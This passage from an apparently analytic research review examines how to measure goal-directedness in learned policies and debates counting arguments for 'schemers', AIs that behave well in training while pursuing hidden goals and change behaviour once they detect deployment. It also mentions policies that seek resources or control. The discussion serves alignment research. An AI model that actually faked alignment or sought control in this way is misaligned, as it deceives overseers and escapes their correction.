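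Turner now holds that counting the functions with some property isn't enough to determine whether training will find one. This caution also applies to arguments that count possible schemers, AIs that only pretend to share their designers' aims. A better argument would require estimating the volume of weights that implements each kind of behaviour, which is much harder. Turner still considers the retargetability theorem informative about agents that do choose actions based on their outcomes, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce.

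## Whether goal-directed policies occupy a distinctive region

The idea that goal-directed policies occupy a distinctive region of weight space combines three claims: that they differ measurably from other policies, that they fill an unusually large or small share of weight space, and that training tends to end at them, whatever their volume. Each claim needs its own evidence, because policies that are easy to recognize can still fill a tiny volume, and training can reach a tiny region if the reward leads there. Measuring the volume of goal-directed policies also requires a way to recognize them first.

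### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of drawing a policy. One picks an action at random for every state. The other gives every transition between states a random reward and then finds an optimal policy for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under the two methods:

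G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

For example, suppose an agent can take outcome A, which ends the episode, or go on and then choose between B and C. The three outcomes have independent random rewards from the same distribution, and there is no discounting. A policy has to specify both choices, even if the second never comes up, so there are four policies. Making each choice uniformly at random gives each policy a probability of 1/4.

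With random rewards, each outcome is best a third of the time, so "go on, then B" and "go on, then C" each have a probability of 1/3 and a score of 4/3. If A is best, the agent takes A, and its unused second choice is equally likely to be B or C, so the two policies that take A each have a probability of 1/6 and a score of 2/3.

These scores measure how many rewards a policy suits, not how reliably the agent gets what it wants, so an agent that wants only A and always gets it still scores below 1. The policy of going on scores higher for the same reason that most rearrangements of a reward lead the agent to the larger set of outcomes.

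In larger environments nobody can list every reward, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier. They toss a coin to decide which method produces each policy, and the classifier learns to predict which method was used. If it gives a probability p that the policy came from random rewards, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). In the example, a perfect classifier would give "go on, then B" a probability of 4/7, so its score would again be 4/3.

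They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. Taking a given action in a given state always led to the same next state, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. The best predictor was whether the policy used these self-loops, followed by how many states it could reach directly from the states it visited, and then by how long it took to start repeating itself. Optimal policies used fewer self-loops and kept more states within reach. Combining the predictors raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than a logistic classifier.

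The difference depended on the structure of the environment. When the transitions were fully random, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were almost all different, and the most common one appeared at most three times. Xu and Rivera conclude that optimal policies are roughly evenly distributed in these environments. But if the environments were the same size as the others, they had 4^10, or about a million, possible policies. A policy with a score of 50 would then appear about once in every two samples of 10,000 rewards, so quite large differences could have gone unnoticed.

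The classifier also failed some tests in Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions of trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the classifier's scores stayed about the same. Replacing about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place raised the scores above those of the undamaged policies. The classifier seems to have learned how often the taxi stays put. They call their results in this game inconclusive.

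Their test on language models provides weaker evidence still. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, computing the loss either on every token or on one random token per text, and trained a classifier to distinguish the versions by their activations. On models fine-tuned with a second set of problems, the classifier correctly ranked one-token training as the sparsest, then ten-token training, then training on all tokens. Xu and Rivera treat a sparse loss as analogous to a reward that depends on only a few states. However, a random token gives roughly the same gradient on average as the whole text, so the models had much the same objective with different amounts of noise. The classifier may have detected the noise.

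### Policies that a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of an agent's actions, one from random guessing and one from a model of an agent that pursues a utility function U with some level of competence.

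For each level of competence, the model is the most random policy that achieves it, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal. In a Markov decision process, where the current state contains everything relevant to the future, it has the form

π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q_β(s, a))

Q_β(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing in the same noisy way, including a bonus for keeping later actions random. The number β sets the competence. At zero the model acts at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal policy. With k possible actions at each step, the score of a policy π is

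MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σₜ (log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/k))]

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the model with a large negative β predicts its moves perfectly.

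The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a starting value of β and compute π_β, working backwards from the last step of the episode.
2. Compare the utility that the real policy and π_β achieve on average.
3. Raise β if the real policy does better, lower it if the real policy does worse, and repeat until the two match.
4. Compute the score with the final β.

If the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts the utility function, which can be a small neural network that assigns a value to each state. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

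MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithm in a 4 × 10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. When they replaced between 10% and 90% of an optimal policy's actions with random ones, its score fell towards zero, whether the algorithm used the true reward or searched for a utility function. They also enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when the algorithm could choose the utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal made up of those squares predicted its path well.

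### Where the measures disagree

In the earlier example, an agent that takes A has an entropy score of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. An agent that follows "go on, then B" makes two such choices and scores 1.39. Going on also scores higher under reward sampling, but there taking A comes out as less goal-directed than the average policy, even though a goal exists that predicts it perfectly. One fitting utility function is enough for the entropy measure, whereas reward sampling measures how much of the whole range of rewards a policy suits.

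The two measures also differ in how they handle unvisited states. Suppose a mouse walks straight to the cheese from its usual starting point, but its policy assigns arbitrary moves to all the other cells. Its entropy score is as high as that of a mouse that would find the cheese from anywhere. Its score under reward sampling would be much lower, because few rewards make all those arbitrary moves optimal at once. The entropy measure can also mislead in the opposite way, because two policies that differ only in their first action may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

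The entropy score also depends on which variables the goal may refer to. Any deterministic policy is perfectly predictable if its goal can be to take exactly the actions it takes, so a language model's score for its own text would mean little. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a treasure only by getting a key, its score for the key is at least as high as for the treasure, so we can't use the measure to determine whether the agent wants the key for its own sake or only needs it to reach the treasure.

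Xu and Rivera compare their method with one by Vanessa Kosoy that makes simplicity explicit. Kosoy's measure gives a policy a high score if some goal and environment can be described in few bits, but any policy that achieves the goal equally well takes many bits to describe. Under the earlier bound on random networks, a policy with a long description has a small volume in weight space, so each high-scoring policy should be rare. But every other policy that does equally well also has a long description, so the bound can't show whether goal-directed policies or others have more volume at equal return.

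All of these measures depend on behaviour or its description, so, like the theorem in *General agents contain world models*, they can't distinguish a network that plans from a lookup table that computes the same policy. Goal-directed policies are therefore distinctive as policies in some environments and by some measures, but we can't infer from this how much of weight space produces them.

### Counting goals

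Some arguments try to answer the question of volume by counting goals. They usually concern schemers, which behave well in training to protect some other goal. Carlsmith discusses the best-known version in *The counting argument for scheming*, part of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). According to this argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training ends, whereas other AIs need a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore more possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one unless something favours the alternatives.

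Carlsmith puts more weight on his "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. Evan Hubinger makes a similar case in terms of bits in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He argues that building the intended goal directly into a model takes a precise specification. There are more ways to build a model that refers to a description of that goal, and more still to build one with any long-term goal and a reason to act as though it shared the intended one.

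Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. If a network is trained on 992 examples of adding two four-digit numbers, about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit those examples, because there are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all other problems. If every function were equally likely, training would practically never find one that can add. But trained networks do learn to add, and wider networks, which can represent more bad functions, usually generalize better.

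Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle.

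The two-weight policy has the same problem. If we draw the probability of stepping right uniformly between 0 and 1, it is about as likely to be near 50% as near 62%. If we instead draw the two weights uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability of stepping right is about eight times as likely to be near 50% as near 62%. Only the second calculation applies to a network with random weights.

The deeper disagreement is over whether goals are the right thing to count. The counting argument is most natural if a network has a general planner and stores its goal separately. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces this design, because a separate planner has to retain information that the current task doesn't need. They prefer to treat goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour.

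Even an explicit internal objective may not determine what a system does. In one example, a language model proposes operation plans for a hospital, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the winner would probably be a plan that exploits the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a clever plot to prevent lawsuits. This is a good reason not to infer a coherent goal from the presence of an objective. But training on real results would penalize such plans and correct the classifier, so the example applies best to situations that training didn't cover.

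Belrose and Pope also give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, evolution can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. They think this doesn't matter, because a system that acts correctly in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every practical sense. A reader's comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives a counterexample from human evolution. Selection produced people whose desires led them to have many children in past environments, but many people with the same desires now choose to have few or none. In South Korea, fertility has fallen to about 0.78 children per woman.

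### Counting weights

In a reply to Belrose and Pope's post, Hubinger points out that the comparison with overfitting counts each function once. He gives the example of a program that has to reproduce points on a straight line. Even if there is only one line, a vast number of programs compute it, because anyone can add comments or other code that has no effect.

Suppose every program is a million bits long. A program that computes the line needs 1,000 of these bits, and a program that memorizes the points needs 500,000. The remaining bits can take any value, which gives 2^999,000 versions of the first program but only 2^500,000 of the second. Counting programs therefore favours generalization. Neural networks behave similarly when a simple function leaves some units unused.

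Hubinger concludes that counting is sound if one counts the right things. The corresponding argument for schemers is that their goal can vary freely, which multiplies the number of settings, as an unused comment in code does. Another comment on Belrose and Pope's post connects this to simplicity and argues that leaving the goal unspecified takes fewer bits than specifying "helpfulness".

The argument depends on how many extra bits scheming requires. Suppose a network has a 50-bit goal slot, and only one of its settings gives the intended goal. Suppose scheming also takes d extra bits, for working out that good behaviour serves the network's goal and for maintaining the pretence. Schemers are then about 2^(50−d) times as numerous as networks with the intended goal. This ratio is about a million to one if d is 30, and about one to a million if d is 70. It also falls if many settings of the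 slot amount to being helpful.

The same comment argues that d should be small for powerful AI, because such a system already needs to plan far ahead. According to the comment, deception also requires extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, but this is a weak reason for optimism. Carlsmith likewise starts from a superintelligent model that understands its situation and earns high reward because it is pursuing some goal, and asks which goal that would be. He separates arguments that rely on a specific account of what SGD favours from those that don't, and puts his hazy version in the second group.

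Belrose and Pope instead expect networks' inductive biases to work against scheming. They cite evidence that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn, and that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes slowly. A schemer, however, has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer in training. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

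Neither piece of evidence supports such a low number. A model that writes out its reasoning can work through a long chain one step at a time. A sign that is subtle in the raw text may also correspond to a large change in the network's internal features, so a slowly changing function of those features could still respond to it.

The participants also disagree about what kind of simplicity matters. Belrose would be shocked if the simplicity bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments with random networks suggest a link, but Teney and colleagues found that the bias varies with the architecture. Counting programs therefore gives some guidance about networks, but it can't replace measurements on the weights.

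One reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* objects that we don't need to know the right measure, because friendly goals are rare under almost any measure that doesn't have a lot of specific information built in to make them common. The post's author replies with an analogy from biology. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal smarter than a mouse would probably give it no legs, yet evolution easily produces smart animals with legs.

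Training supplies specific information through billions of examples and rewards, but schemers would fit this information too. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped because an agent that ignored the coin then lost reward. A successful schemer would lose no reward, so more varied training might not remove it. We can therefore learn little about schemers from simple agents that can't scheme.

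### What the measurements show

In the earlier comparison by Scherlis and Belrose, the poisoned classifier ended with a smaller volume than the normal one. Networks that generalize well can therefore occupy more volume, even though far more functions generalize badly. Neither network was an agent with a goal, so the result supports measuring volume but doesn't show how the volume of schemers would compare.

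The grid experiment is the closest test for agents. Elliott and colleagues found three main phases, and the policy that goes to the cheese wherever it is (phase 3) had the highest local learning coefficient of the three. This counts against the plain claim that goal-directed policies occupy more of weight space because they are simple.

However, the experiment doesn't compare policies with goals to policies without them. The phase 2b mouse also has a goal, which is to reach the corner. Even the phase 1 mouse, which moves up or left at random, gets closer to the corner than a mouse that moves at random in all four directions. Its entropy score for that goal is therefore positive, since the score is zero only if a policy does exactly as well on average as random moves in all four directions. With each phase, the mouse's moves depended more on the position of the cheese. The phases also differed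 in regret, so the experiment doesn't compare volumes at equal return.

Elliott and colleagues conjecture that generally useful behaviour could have the advantage in a more varied setting, where an agent trains in many environments and can easily recognize which one it is in. The optimal policy acts differently in each environment. But gathering resources or gaining control may help in most of them, and one policy that does so everywhere may be simpler to represent than many tailored ones. A Bayesian learner could then prefer the general policy even though it earns less reward.

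The formula for the critical sample size shows how long this preference could last. Suppose the tailored policy has an LLC of 2,000, the general one has an LLC of 500, and the general one's regret is higher by 0.01. Then n*/log n* is 150,000, and the general policy stays more probable until the learner has seen about 2.2 million trajectories. These numbers are illustrative, as Elliott and colleagues didn't test the conjecture. The conjecture also requires the general behaviour to be simpler for the network, which it may not be. "Gather resources" is a short phrase, but the behaviour may require different skills in each environment.

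The conjecture is compatible with the high LLC in phase 3, because a goal that depends on the observation adds complexity when there is only one task but may replace many separate rules when there are many tasks.

Training on reward favours goal-directed policies in at least one weak sense. Any policy that earns more reward than random actions has a positive entropy score for the training reward, so successful training starts with a network that acts at random and produces one whose actions the reward helps to predict. This is true of policies that rely on reflexes as well as those that plan, and it doesn't show that the agent will pursue the same outcome elsewhere. The Craftax agent apparently relied on reflexes, whereas Brown and Young's agents had fairly consistent preferences.

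### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would compare the volumes of goal-directed and reflex-based policies that earn the same return. It could use small grid levels in which an agent has to fetch a named object, with a fixed network and a fixed distribution of initial weights. Researchers would have to do four things:

1. Estimate the total volume of weights whose return in the training levels exceeds a threshold, for example with the Wang–Landau method that Pakman and colleagues used to count rare weight settings.
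2. Sort samples of these weights by what the agents do in new levels. A goal-directed agent should still reach the named object by a short route, while an agent with separate reflexes should succeed only where the layout resembles its training.
3. Check the mechanism by editing the network's internal representation of the target. If the agent computes its route from a shared goal variable, its later moves should fit the edited target, including in levels that played no part in finding the edit.
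4. Train many networks from different random seeds and record how often each kind appears.

The first three steps give the ratio of volumes, and the last gives the ratio of training results. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives ρ from the earlier equation, the factor by which training favours one kind of policy beyond the effect of its volume. Local estimates around a few trained agents wouldn't give these totals.

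Repeating the experiment with more objects would test the conjecture about general behaviour. If the earlier argument for a shared navigator is right, goal-directed policies should occupy a larger share of the volume as the number of objects increases. If their share stayed small while training kept finding them, the explanation would have to be the optimizer's path or how the reward guides it.
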